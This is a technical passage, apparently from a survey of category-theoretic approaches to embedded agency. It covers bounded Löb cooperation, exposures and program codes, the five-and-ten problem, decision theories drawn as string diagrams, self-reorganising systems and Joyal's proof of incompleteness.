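FairBot as defined can search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer can run it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do for large k. All of them gave either a wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

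The bounded version of Löb's theorem tracks the length of each proof. If "p implies q" has a proof of a characters and p has a proof of b characters, then q has a proof of at most a + b + c characters, where c is a constant. Writing the number k takes about log k characters. If a statement has a proof of k characters, the formal system can prove that this proof exists in at most ℰ(k) characters. Critch expects ℰ(k) to grow only in proportion to k in well-designed theorem provers.

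Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) for each number k, and a computable limit f(k) on proof length. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of ℰ(c log k). Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For two copies of the bounded FairBot, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k. If ℰ(k) grows in proportion to k, the condition holds, because k eventually exceeds any multiple of log k. The two programs then cooperate once k is large enough.

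Critch extends this to pairs of different programs. Such a program must cooperate whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that its opponent cooperates with it. "Sufficiently short" means at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The theorem has three conditions:

- ℰ(c log k) must grow more slowly than k for every constant c.
- There must be a function f that grows faster than every such ℰ(c log k) but more slowly than k.
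- G must be increasing, and G(ℓ) must be greater than 6f(2^ℓ).

If ℰ(k) grows in proportion to k, one can choose f(k) = (log₂ k)². Then 6f(2^ℓ) is 6ℓ², so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, this adds 7 million characters to the limit. Any two programs that meet these conditions cooperate with each other once both their parameters exceed some threshold.

The result shows that cooperation by proof doesn't require an infinite search, but it doesn't make the search practical. Critch's theorem gives no value for the threshold, and it limits the length of proofs, not the time needed to find them. Trying every text of up to k characters takes time exponential in k. Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to misleading proofs about its own action or prevent it from trusting a successor's proofs.

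### Exposures

In these results, programs and their codes belong to logic, and no category contains both. One way to build such a category is to give each object A a companion object QA, whose elements are codes for elements of A. If Q were a functor, the standard kind of map between categories, it would preserve equality, so two programs that are the same arrow would have the same code.

Kavvos uses the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, to show the danger of turning values into code. Let I be the identity function. Applying I to itself gives I again, so "I" and "I applied to I" are equal, and any function in the language must return the same result for both. Their texts differ, so no such function can return the code of its argument. Mitchell Wand considered adding an operation that reads its argument's code. Two programs are then interchangeable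 in every context only if their texts are the same, apart from variable names.

The only forbidden operation is one that takes a value and returns its code. A function can still take the codes of M and N and return the code of "M applied to N", take a piece of code and return the code of that code, or run code.

Kavvos therefore uses P-categories, which Djordje Čubrić, Peter Dybjer and Philip Scott introduced. A P-category has a relation ∼ that holds between two arrows when they have the same behaviour, even if the arrows are different. The category laws hold only up to this relation. For example, f∘identity ∼ f, but the two sides may be different programs.

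An *exposure* is a map Q from one P-category to another, or to itself, that satisfies three conditions:

- It sends identities to identities, up to ∼.
- It respects composition: Q(g∘f) ∼ Qg∘Qf.
- If Qf ∼ Qg, then f ∼ g.

Unlike a functor, an exposure Q can send two arrows with the same behaviour to arrows with different behaviour. Kavvos calls arrows f and g intensionally equal if Qf and Qg have the same behaviour, written Qf ∼ Qg.

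For example, the texts "1/2" and "2/4" are codes for the same fraction. One program returns its input unchanged, and another reduces it to lowest terms. Both are the identity as functions on numbers, but Q turns each program into a function on codes. Given "2/4", the first function returns "2/4" and the second returns "1/2", so the programs are equal but not intensionally equal. A third program doubles a fraction by doubling its numerator. It turns "1/4" into "2/4", which the reducing program turns into "1/2". Running these two programs' functions on codes in sequence gives the function that Q assigns to the composite program.

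This setting can also represent CliqueBot. Let A be the space of policies. An element of QA is a policy together with a program that carries it out. CliqueBot compares programs, so it can be an arrow from QA to the set of actions but not an arrow from A.

An agent can use programs' codes for more than recognising copies. Suppose it wants to know whether at least one of two programs returns "true", and either might run for ever. If it can only ask for a program's value, it may get stuck on the first program it tries. If it has both codes, it can alternate between the programs, running one step at a time, and stop as soon as one returns "true".

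#### Programs that receive their own code

CliqueBot needs its own code as well as its opponent's. Kavvos describes this with intensional fixed points. Given an arrow t from QA to A, an intensional fixed point is an element a of A such that

a ∼ t(code of a).

For CliqueBot, t takes a code e and returns the policy "cooperate if the opponent's code is e, otherwise defect". A fixed point of t is a policy, implemented by some program, that cooperates only with exact copies of that program.

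Several classical results have this form. Kleene's second recursion theorem is that for any computable f, there is a program e whose output on every input y is f(e, y), so a programmer can write a program as if it already had its own code. The diagonal lemma, which supplied ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, is the corresponding fact about sentences. Kavvos fully works out the example based on computable functions. Kavvos also describes numbering the sentences of Peano arithmetic as an exposure, but only sketches this case, which depends on unproved assumptions about the numbering. Kavvos adapts Lawvere's argument to a table indexed by codes to prove that intensional fixed points exist under suitable conditions.

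If we read QA as □A, an intensional fixed point turns an arrow from □A to A into an element of A. This has the same form as Löb's rule, which derives A from □A → A. An agent that can run any code has an arrow from □A to A for every A, so the rule produces an element of every A. If these objects stood for statements, every statement would be provable, but for programs the result is only a program that keeps running its own code and never returns an answer.

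FairBot's □ means "provable", and Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove □P → P for every P. In Kavvos's system, □ means "code for", so going from □A to A just means running the code. As a result, some programs never halt. If A contains only the actions 0 and 1 and the agent can run code, intensional fixed points can't exist for every t, because "run this code and do the opposite" would have no consistent result. A therefore has to allow for programs that give no answer.

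Exposures meet both halves of the composition requirement. The code of a composite comes from the codes of its parts, and the operation that combines them is itself an arrow, so an agent in the category can use it. This is enough for the third test, which requires an agent to tell apart programs with the same outputs and to use the difference. But there is generally no arrow from A to QA, so an agent that only observes another's behaviour can't obtain its code this way, and the interface between them has to carry the code.

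### The monoidal computer

Dusko Pavlovic's monoidal computer, introduced in *Monoidal computer I* (2012), treats programs as a type of data. *Monoidal computer III* (2017) describes it as a symmetric monoidal category with some additional structure. Arrows in such a category can be composed in sequence or in parallel. In string diagrams of the monoidal computer, boxes represent computations and the strings between them carry data. Two boxes connected by a string run one after the other, and two boxes side by side with no string between them run in parallel.

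The additional structure includes a type of programs and a box that runs a given program on a given input. Every computation has at least one program. If a computation takes two inputs, another box turns the first input into a program that takes the second.

This makes it possible to compute the code of a composite program. Consider the computation that takes two programs, p and q, and an input a, runs p on a, and then runs q on the result. If we treat the pair (p, q) as the first input and a as the second, there must be a box that turns (p, q) into a single program for "p, then q". An agent inside the diagram can use this box like any other.

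The laws of composition need not hold for source code. When three programs run in sequence, grouping them differently does not change the result. But if the agent combines the code of p and q and then adds r, it may get a different text than if it combines q and r and then puts p in front. The two resulting programs compute the same thing, but CliqueBot would treat them as different opponents.

A box in the diagram also doesn't show which of its many programs is running. So if one agent is to read another's code, the modeller has to draw the second agent's program as data on a string, with one branch leading to the reader and another to the box that runs it. With exposures, each arrow can keep its code, and Q makes the code available. The monoidal computer is simpler because it needs only one kind of equality, but the modeller has to decide in advance whose code will be visible.

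### Kosoy's language for hypotheses about computations

An agent may have a program's code but not enough time to run it, in which case it needs beliefs about what the code will do. Vanessa Kosoy's post on the Alignment Forum sketches a compositional language for such beliefs, built from automata, which are simple machines with a limited set of states.

An automaton can read an expression from the inside out. For example, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" labels the 3 in (3 + 4) × 2 as odd, the 4 as even, their sum as odd, and the whole product as even, without ever calculating 14. The state for each expression depends only on the states for its parts and the operation that joins them, so the automaton is compositional by definition. A different automaton could count plus signs and so distinguish "2 + 2" from "4", although they have the same value. The modeller can also declare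 some expressions equivalent in advance, so that no automaton distinguishes them.

Joining automata can make a hypothesis much shorter. Suppose an agent wants to check whether a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats every 20 symbols. A single automaton would need at least 2²⁰ states, or about a million, to remember the last 20 symbols. In Kosoy's language, the agent can instead use 20 automata with a few dozen states each, one for each position in the cycle. This matters for the second test because an embedded agent has to store its hypotheses in limited space.

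Suppose an agent can't work out f(7) and considers "even" and "odd" equally likely. An ordinary probabilistic automaton would treat the two copies of f(7) in f(7) + f(7) as independent, and give the sum a probability of 1/2 of being odd. But the sum is certain to be even, because both copies have the same value. Kosoy solves this by having identical computations read the same random bits, so that their results always match. An agent whose world contains copies of its own program needs beliefs in which identical computations always give the same result.

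The language can also refer to itself. A diagram of automata is also an expression, so an automaton that produces outputs can build a new diagram while it runs, and a component called the meta-vertex then runs that diagram. Kosoy uses this to compare two texts, which CliqueBot has to do and the language can't otherwise do. The machine turns the first text into a chain of small checkers, one for each symbol. Each checker tests whether the first symbol of its input matches its own, removes that symbol, and passes on the rest. A final checker tests whether anything is left. The meta-vertex then runs the chain on the second text.

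Without restrictions, machines with this component can simulate any computer, so they may run forever. Kosoy suggests giving each diagram a level and allowing it to run only diagrams of lower levels. This prevents infinite loops, but it also prevents a diagram from running a copy of itself.

Kosoy presents all this as a sketch, and its weakest point is composition. Kosoy isn't sure that joining two of the machines that produce outputs always gives another such machine. A version with function spaces was supposed to guarantee this and let a machine use its own description, but David Jaz Myers found an error in it. Kosoy thinks this version can probably be repaired, but the post doesn't contain a corrected construction.

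## Evaluating actions the agent will not take

An agent that can reason about its own code may be able to prove which action it will take. The fourth test is whether it can still sensibly evaluate the actions it will not take. An agent can fail this test even in a very simple situation that it knows everything about.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's code. The world, U, outputs 10 if the agent, A, outputs 10, and outputs 5 if A outputs 5. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

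"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find.
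2. The agent then has a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
3. The world therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A = 10" is false. In logic, "if Q then R" is true whenever Q is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if P is provable, then P is true. The agent's proof system has both programs' code, so it can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

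The logic is valid and P is true, but the agent misuses P. "If A = 10 then U = 0" only rules out the case where the agent takes the $10 and gets something other than 0. The agent treats it as a forecast of what it would get by taking the $10. "If A = 10 then U = 10" also follows from U's code. Both sentences can be true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and together they prove that it doesn't.

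Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. To avoid it, the agent needs a sensible answer to a logical counterfactual, namely what would happen if it took the $10.

### Attempted repairs

The agent above is biased, because any suitable proof makes it take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions lead to, then take the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since U's code gives a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world is harder to predict. If we replace U with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

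Garrabrant conjectured informally that proof length could identify the right counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 2, but would take action 1 and receive nothing if its proof system were inconsistent. The conjecture then implies that action 1 leads to nothing, but only because taking it would be a sign of inconsistency.

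Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. To work out what to expect from an action, the agent divides by the probability of taking that action, which is 0 if the agent knows it won't take it. Allowing for hardware faults makes the calculation possible but can give silly answers. For example, an agent may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, so it always turns left.

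The agent could also try each action at random now and then. This teaches it what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft, but wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

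Another repair is the "chicken rule", which a comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes as taking the $10 if the agent proves that A = 5. Suppose the agent applies this rule first and has time for slightly longer proofs. A proof of P, combined with U's code, would give a proof that A = 5. The agent would then take the $10 and get 10, so P would be false. Therefore, a proof system that proves only true sentences can't prove P. But the rule works by keeping the agent from knowing its own choice, and it doesn't define what the other choice would lead to.

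One could also withhold the agent's source code from the proof system. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that this restores the barrier between the decision process and everything else. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* suggests having the agent construct counterfactual agents and reason about those instead of itself. This gives the right answer in the 5-10 problem, because a program that always takes the $10 gets 10. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, anyone who can plug different agents into a world has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work".

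### Why open games avoid the problem

In an open game, the context includes a function k that gives an outcome for every move, including those the player will not make. If the player can take $5 or $10, then k(5) = 5 and k(10) = 10, and the best response is to take the $10. A proof about the player's actual move cannot change k, because k doesn't come from that move. The counterfactual outcome is an input to the game, so the player only has to compare two numbers.

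If we join the agent to its world and keep only the result, we lose k. The result records that the agent took the $5 and got 5, which would be true whether the $10 bill was worth 10 or nothing. To recover k, we need to know how the system was put together and which part of it to vary.

### Cutting a diagram

String diagrams record how a system was put together, so we can replace one part. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, use this to represent interventions, such as assigning people at random to smoke or not. Each variable has a box whose inputs are its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, we discard the box's inputs and replace the box with a source that gives every value with equal probability, leaving the other boxes unchanged. To find the effect of a particular value, we look only at the cases in which the source produced it.

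In the main example, a hidden factor may influence both smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. In the invented data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. After the cut, the figures are 54% and 25%, so smoking causes some but not all of the original difference.

We can calculate the 54% without running a trial. About 59% of smokers have tar. If we average over smokers and non-smokers in proportion to their numbers, the cancer rate is about 76% with tar and 23% without. Someone made to smoke therefore has a cancer risk of 0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23, or about 54%.

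This calculation assumes that no wire runs from the hidden factor to tar, which is a claim about the world. Jacobs and colleagues take the causal diagram as given. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) develops more general rules for interventions, but also starts from a given graph.

Surgery handles the five-and-ten problem. We replace the agent's box with "take the $10", and the world outputs 10. This causes no contradiction, because the replacement also removes the code that made the agent take the $5.

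### Newcomb's problem

Knowing where to cut is harder if something in the world predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, box A contains $1,000 and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

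We can draw the agent's policy as a wire that splits in two. One branch leads to the agent's action, and the other leads to the predictor and then to box B. There are two natural places to cut:

| Where we cut | Only box B | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| At the action, with probability p that box B is full | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Before the policy is copied | $990,000 | $11,000 |

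If we cut at the action, the prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for any p. If we cut before the copy, the prediction changes along with the action. Taking both boxes then gives $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, for an average of $11,000.

Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, uses the first cut, and functional decision theory uses the second. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines the latter as choosing the best output for the agent's decision function instead of the best physical act. The diagram can express both theories, and the rules for cutting it don't favour either.

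Evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on its being taken, without cutting the action off from its causes. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, represent this in diagrams whose processes can fail. One component compares two wires and lets through only the cases in which they match. For Newcomb's problem, they use it to require that the prediction match the action, and also to select the cases in which the agent takes a given action. Taking only box B then has the higher expected utility.

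This method fails for an action that has probability 0, because there are no cases to average. It also keeps correlations that the agent can't use. Suppose a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable. Evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Both causal and functional decision theory recommend smoking, since neither cut changes whether the agent has the lesion.

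Even evidential decision theory's recommendation can depend on how one draws the diagram. If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees that box B is full, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the theory recommends taking both boxes, while Di Lavore and Román conclude that it recommends taking only box B. Di Lavore and Román's general method conditions on the action, and Yudkowsky and Soares also condition on what the agent sees.

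### When there is no shared wire

So far, the agent and the predictor have received copies of one policy. Suppose instead that the predictor runs f′, a program written independently in another language, and that someone has proved that f′ always gives the same answer as the agent's program f. The diagram now shows f and f′ separately, with no shared wire supplying their answers. If we cut f, f′ doesn't change, so the calculation again favors taking both boxes, by $1,000.

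Treating the two programs as one arrow because they behave identically is not enough to fix this, since surgery also depends on how the process is drawn. For a deterministic program, running it once and copying the answer is the same arrow as copying the input and running the program twice. Only the first diagram has a wire that carries the answer to both places, so the two diagrams can lead to different choices even though they represent the same process.

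Giving the two boxes the same label doesn't help either. The cut that Jacobs and colleagues define would replace each box with its own random source, so with two possible answers, the prediction and the action would match only half the time.

### What functional decision theory asks for

Functional decision theory should treat f and f′ alike. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, because both answers depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When an agent imagines its decision function giving a different output, it should change everything that subjunctively depends on that function and leave everything else alone.

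The agent therefore needs an operation that takes a sentence such as "my function returns 'only box B'" and revises its beliefs as if the sentence were true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it isn't clear how to define this operation. They instead give the agent a graph of how logical and physical facts depend on each other, and cut it like a causal graph. Kleene's recursion theorem lets the agent have a node for its own function without knowing the function's value. But someone has to supply the graph, and they say that working out how to infer it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presents a version of the theory in a philosophy journal, also relies on subjunctive dependence.

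### The objection that the dependence is undefined

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. On this approach, if the agent's function returned "both boxes" when it actually returns "only box B", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's beliefs would also become incoherent, because it would still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Functional decision theory also doesn't specify what to hold fixed under the supposition, such as the function's answers to other problems.

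Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes only box B, which is at least possible. This works if the predictor examined the agent, because the agent's character then causally affects the prediction. It doesn't work for a program that someone wrote independently. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function. They reply that the predictor is still predicting the original function, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently.

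The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on whether the minus sign means "positive" there. MacAskill also considers a predictor that doesn't model the agent at all and knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He argues that functional decision theory would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes.

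*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* goes further and argues that the theory makes no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. This seems too strong if someone has proved that the two programs are equivalent. But most real predictors only approximate the people they predict, and the objection is hard to answer in those cases.

### Replies

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, mostly about how predictors would respond. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, however, because they don't yet know whether the conjecture is false, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem has already proved that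 it won't take the $10.

Another reply, from a commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, is that causal graphs have the same weakness, since it isn't clear what an intervention fundamentally is. But people can test a causal graph's predictions, for instance by running a clinical trial, while no experiment can make a fixed function return a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is a convincing account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but none for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

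Demski, replying to MacAskill, says the vagueness was partly deliberate, because functional decision theory was meant to cover a family of theories. One member, updateless decision theory, has a clear criterion, which is to choose the policy with the highest expected value under the agent's initial beliefs. For a single player in a game with a known tree of moves, this requires no logical counterfactuals. But whoever draws the tree decides that the predictor's simulation and the agent's real choice follow the same policy, so the dependence between them is again an input.

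This criterion also shows why people can disagree even when the dependence is clear. In one of MacAskill's cases, the agent can take the left box, which visibly contains a live bomb, or pay $100 to take the empty right box. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it predicted "right". According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if the agent's function had returned "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the agent can see the bomb. Demski defends the choice as the best policy when judged by the agent's original beliefs. They disagree about whether to hold fixed what the agent has seen.

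### Which equations to keep

Category theory partly answers Schwarz's first worry. Everything follows from a false supposition only if we keep all the facts that contradict it. When surgery replaces a box, it also removes the facts that determined the box's output.

This idea extends to a predictor with its own program. Suppose the language of diagrams includes the equation f = f′, and we replace f with the constant answer "only box B". If the replacement is a functor, it must respect every equation in the language, so it must replace f′ with the same constant. The prediction then changes with the action, although no wire connects them. If the predictor's final report is wrong 1% of the time, the average payoffs are again $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both boxes.

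But suppose the agent actually takes both boxes, and the language also includes the equation f = "both boxes". The replacement would then have to make "only box B" equal to "both boxes", which is the contradiction Schwarz describes. The modeller has to keep f = f′ and leave out f = "both boxes", even though both are provable.

Keeping every equation between two programs doesn't work either. Let g be a program that checks whether 7 is prime and returns "both boxes" if it is. If f also returns "both boxes", then f = g is provable. Keeping this equation would mean that the agent could change the result of g's test by choosing differently.

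Another commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* suggests a way to separate these cases. Two agents run the same program in languages that differ only in swapping upper-case and lower-case letters. We can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, without working out what this program does. The equation f = g can be proved only by calculating both answers. On this view, f′ depends on f if learning the output of one would help a reasoner who hasn't yet calculated the other.

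This criterion is promising, but it makes dependence relative to what the reasoner has already worked out. It also needs a precise way to tell whether a proof goes through the outputs, and the failed conjecture about proof length suggests this may be difficult. The criterion doesn't yet cover predictors that are only approximately right.

The other constructions for reasoning about code don't fill this gap. Exposures can distinguish f from f′, but they don't determine which programs should change together. Kosoy's language makes identical computations give identical results, but the modeller declares which different expressions are equivalent. Agents with reflective universal inductors can learn that similar programs act alike, which is evidence about what another program does, but it doesn't establish what that program would do if the agent's own function had a different output. No categorical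 account yet seems to derive the right equations from the programs themselves, so on the fourth test the modeller still has to supply equations that the agent is supposed to work out.

Rewriting the predictor's program in another language is one way to test a proposed solution to this problem. If the agent's choice changes even though both programs give the same answers, the original choice depended on how the modeller drew the diagram.

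## Reasoning about and changing one's own composition

An agent that considers replacing one of its parts has to evaluate an action that mainly affects itself. The fifth test requires the agent to do this and to have grounds for trusting the result. This ability is easily confused with a weaker one. For example, an electrician can move a thermostat's wire from a broken temperature sensor to a working one, and a thermostat with a selector switch can make the same change by itself. To reason about its own composition, the thermostat would also have to be able to prove that the change won't leave the heater on in a hot room.

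In any framework for open systems, a modeller can act as the electrician by composing the same parts with a different lens. The modeller is also the one who splits a Cartesian frame into subagents. The selector switch and the proof need further constructions from different branches of category theory.

### Wiring that responds to signals

Shapiro and Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, describe systems whose connections change with what flows through them. Such a system has a set of states, a rule that assigns a wiring to each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the parts' outputs and the external input. The organisation of the parts is therefore itself an open system whose outputs are wirings.

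Suppose there are two parts that each store one bit. At each step, a part outputs its stored bit and replaces it with the bit it receives. There are two wirings:

- **Series:** the first part receives the outside bit, the second receives the first part's output, and the whole outputs what the second part outputs.
- **Parallel:** both parts receive the outside bit, and the whole outputs 1 only if both parts output 1.

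The rule for switching is to use the parallel wiring next if the two outputs differ and the series wiring if they match. Here is a run that starts in series with both bits at 0:

| Step | Wiring | Stored bits | Outside bit | Output of the whole | Next wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | series | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | series |
| 2 | series | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | parallel |
| 3 | parallel | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | parallel |
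| 4 | parallel | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | series |

The switching changes the output. If the wiring were always in series, the output at step 3 would be 1, the bit that entered at step 1.

But the modeller chose both wirings in advance. These interfaces allow 16 × 65,536 = 1,048,576 wirings. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to turn the parts' outputs into one bit for the outside. For each of the eight combinations of the parts' outputs and the outside bit, the wiring can send the parts any of four pairs of bits, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to set their inputs. A system with enough states could use all these wirings, but none of them adds a third part, gives a part a second input or changes what a part does with the bit it receives. The modeller also writes the switching rule, and no signal can alter it.

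For each part, this is rewiring from outside, because neither part stores the wiring. In the whole system, the wiring is one of three internal bits. An outsider sees an ordinary Moore machine with eight states and a fixed interface, and its update map doesn't mark which bit is the wiring.

For any choice of interfaces, Shapiro and Spivak also construct a universal organisation. Its states are all the possible plans, including infinite ones, for changing the wiring in response to signals. Every other organisation on those interfaces maps into it in exactly one way. Even so, every step of every plan uses a wiring from the same set.

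### When the parts are organisations too

An operad is a structure for combining several things into one, so it suits wholes that are parts of larger wholes. In a dynamic operad, each way of combining is a state that signals can change. In a dynamic category, the arrows between objects are also states that signals can change. In both cases, updating a composite must give the same result as updating its pieces and then composing them.

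One example is a prediction market in which a group averages its members' forecasts, weighted by how much it trusts each member. Once the outcome is known, the group multiplies its trust in each member by the probability that member gave the outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two equally trusted members put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4, so the group's forecast is 0.6. If it rains, the group's trust in the first member rises to 2/3 and its trust in the second falls to 1/3.

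Suppose the first member is itself a group of two equally trusted forecasters, who said 0.9 and 0.7. After the rain, this smaller group's trust in the 0.9 forecaster becomes 9/16, so that forecaster's share of the whole is 2/3 × 9/16 = 3/8. If we instead treat all three forecasters as one group, this forecaster starts with a share of 1/4 and ends with 1/4 × 0.9 / 0.6, which is also 3/8. Shapiro and Spivak prove that the two calculations always agree.

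This compositional result covers systems that reorganise themselves, but only mildly. Every forecaster must give every outcome a nonzero probability, so trust never falls to zero and the group never drops a member. It also never gains one. Shapiro and Spivak's other example is the training of neural networks, where feedback adjusts a part's parameters but not their number or the form of the function. Training can change how strongly the parts affect each other, but it can't add or remove parts.

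### Agents that manage other agents

The two-part system follows its switching rule without comparing the wirings. To choose a wiring for a reason, an agent needs some model of what each one would lead to. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) builds agents from two halves. One half is a generative model, a randomised open system that outputs predicted observations and receives actions. The other is a controller, whose states are probability distributions over the model's states. When an observation arrives, the controller updates its distribution and picks an action. Together, the halves form a closed system, so the agent can run its model forward to see where a plan leads.

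A manager is an agent whose model outputs wirings. If it has two workers, the manager's model combines its own state with the workers' predictions into a prediction for the whole team, and turns an action for the team into an action for each worker. The manager's controller passes an observation to each worker, observes their actions, updates its beliefs and chooses the team's action. The manager and workers together have the interface of a single agent, so another manager can use them as a worker.

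Smithe defines this construction, and the rules for composing managers with workers follow from the definition. But the definition specifies only the input and output types of the controller's maps, so a controller that ignores every observation and always picks the same action also qualifies. Unlike the interpretation maps of Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, the definition doesn't require beliefs to update consistently, so it doesn't guarantee that a manager has good reasons for the wiring it chooses.

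#### Meta-agents

Smithe also describes "meta-agents", which alter their own structure. They are only a proposal, in a paper that Smithe presents as work in progress. The idea starts by turning any category into an interface, with one output for each object and, at that object, one input for each arrow that leaves it. For the two-part system, we could use a category with the objects "series" and "parallel", an arrow each way between them, and the two identities. Its interface is 2y², because the system has two actions in each of the two wirings, to stay or to switch.

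Smithe proposes applying this to a category whose objects are generative models with their interfaces, so that an agent's plan would be a sequence of changes to its own structure. Smithe suggests that such an agent might look for the structure that best explains its observations, and writes down the agent's interface but doesn't construct the agent. A logic for stating agents' goals and safety constraints is similarly incomplete, and Smithe's one example treats a prior distribution over a model's states as a simple kind of predicate.

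The modeller would still have to supply the list of structures, because an interface needs a set of outputs and the collection of all models is too large to be a set. If the modeller allowed only finite models with finite interfaces, the list would be infinite, so the meta-agent's own interface would be infinite and the meta-agent would not be on the list. A more carefully designed list might include it, but Smithe doesn't give one.

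### A category that contains a copy of itself

None of these agents can prove anything about its own wiring. That requires a category that can describe itself. The mathematician André Joyal used one to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He lectured on the proof in 1973 but never published it. *Gödel's Incompleteness after Joyal* (van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2020) reconstructs the proof and also covers the second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem.

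The proof uses arithmetic universes, which are categories where one can form pairs, subsets defined by equations, disjoint unions, lists, and quotients, which treat related elements as equal. Lists allow recursion, which is enough for working with codes of formulas and proofs. An arithmetic universe need not have function spaces. One arithmetic universe, U, is initial, meaning that it maps into every other in exactly one way that preserves this structure.

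The construction of U begins with the natural numbers and algorithms that use only loops of a length known in advance. At this stage, the arrows are closer to programs than to functions, because two algorithms that always give the same output can be different arrows if these limited methods can't prove that they agree.

The construction is explicit enough to carry out again inside U. This produces an internal copy of U, with one object whose elements are codes for U's objects, another whose elements are codes for its arrows, and a map that composes the codes. The copy is a quoted model, so the earlier counting argument doesn't rule it out. An agent that reasoned in U could therefore describe how its own methods of reasoning fit together and, whenever a derivation exists, prove that two particular composites are equal.

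For every statement φ that it can form, U proves that φ implies □φ, where □φ means that the copy proves φ. Peano arithmetic can't do this for all of its statements. U can because it can form only statements that a finite search would confirm if they were true. "There is a proof of a contradiction" is such a statement, but "there is no proof of a contradiction" isn't. U can express its copy's consistency only as the claim that the copy's inconsistency implies a falsehood. According to *Categorical structure in coherent theory of arithmetic* (2023), a related category has the same limitation because its theory lacks negation.

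#### What incompleteness forbids

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if U is consistent, it can't prove that its internal copy is consistent. In outline, the proof runs as follows, where "refutes" means "proves equivalent to a falsehood":

1. U can list all the copy's formulas about a single number. Let D be the set of numbers n for which the copy refutes the n-th formula when applied to n.
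2. "n is in D" is itself such a formula, so it has a number, d. Let G be the statement that d is in D. Then G holds exactly when the copy refutes G.
3. U proves that G implies □G. So if G holds, the copy both proves and refutes G, and is inconsistent.
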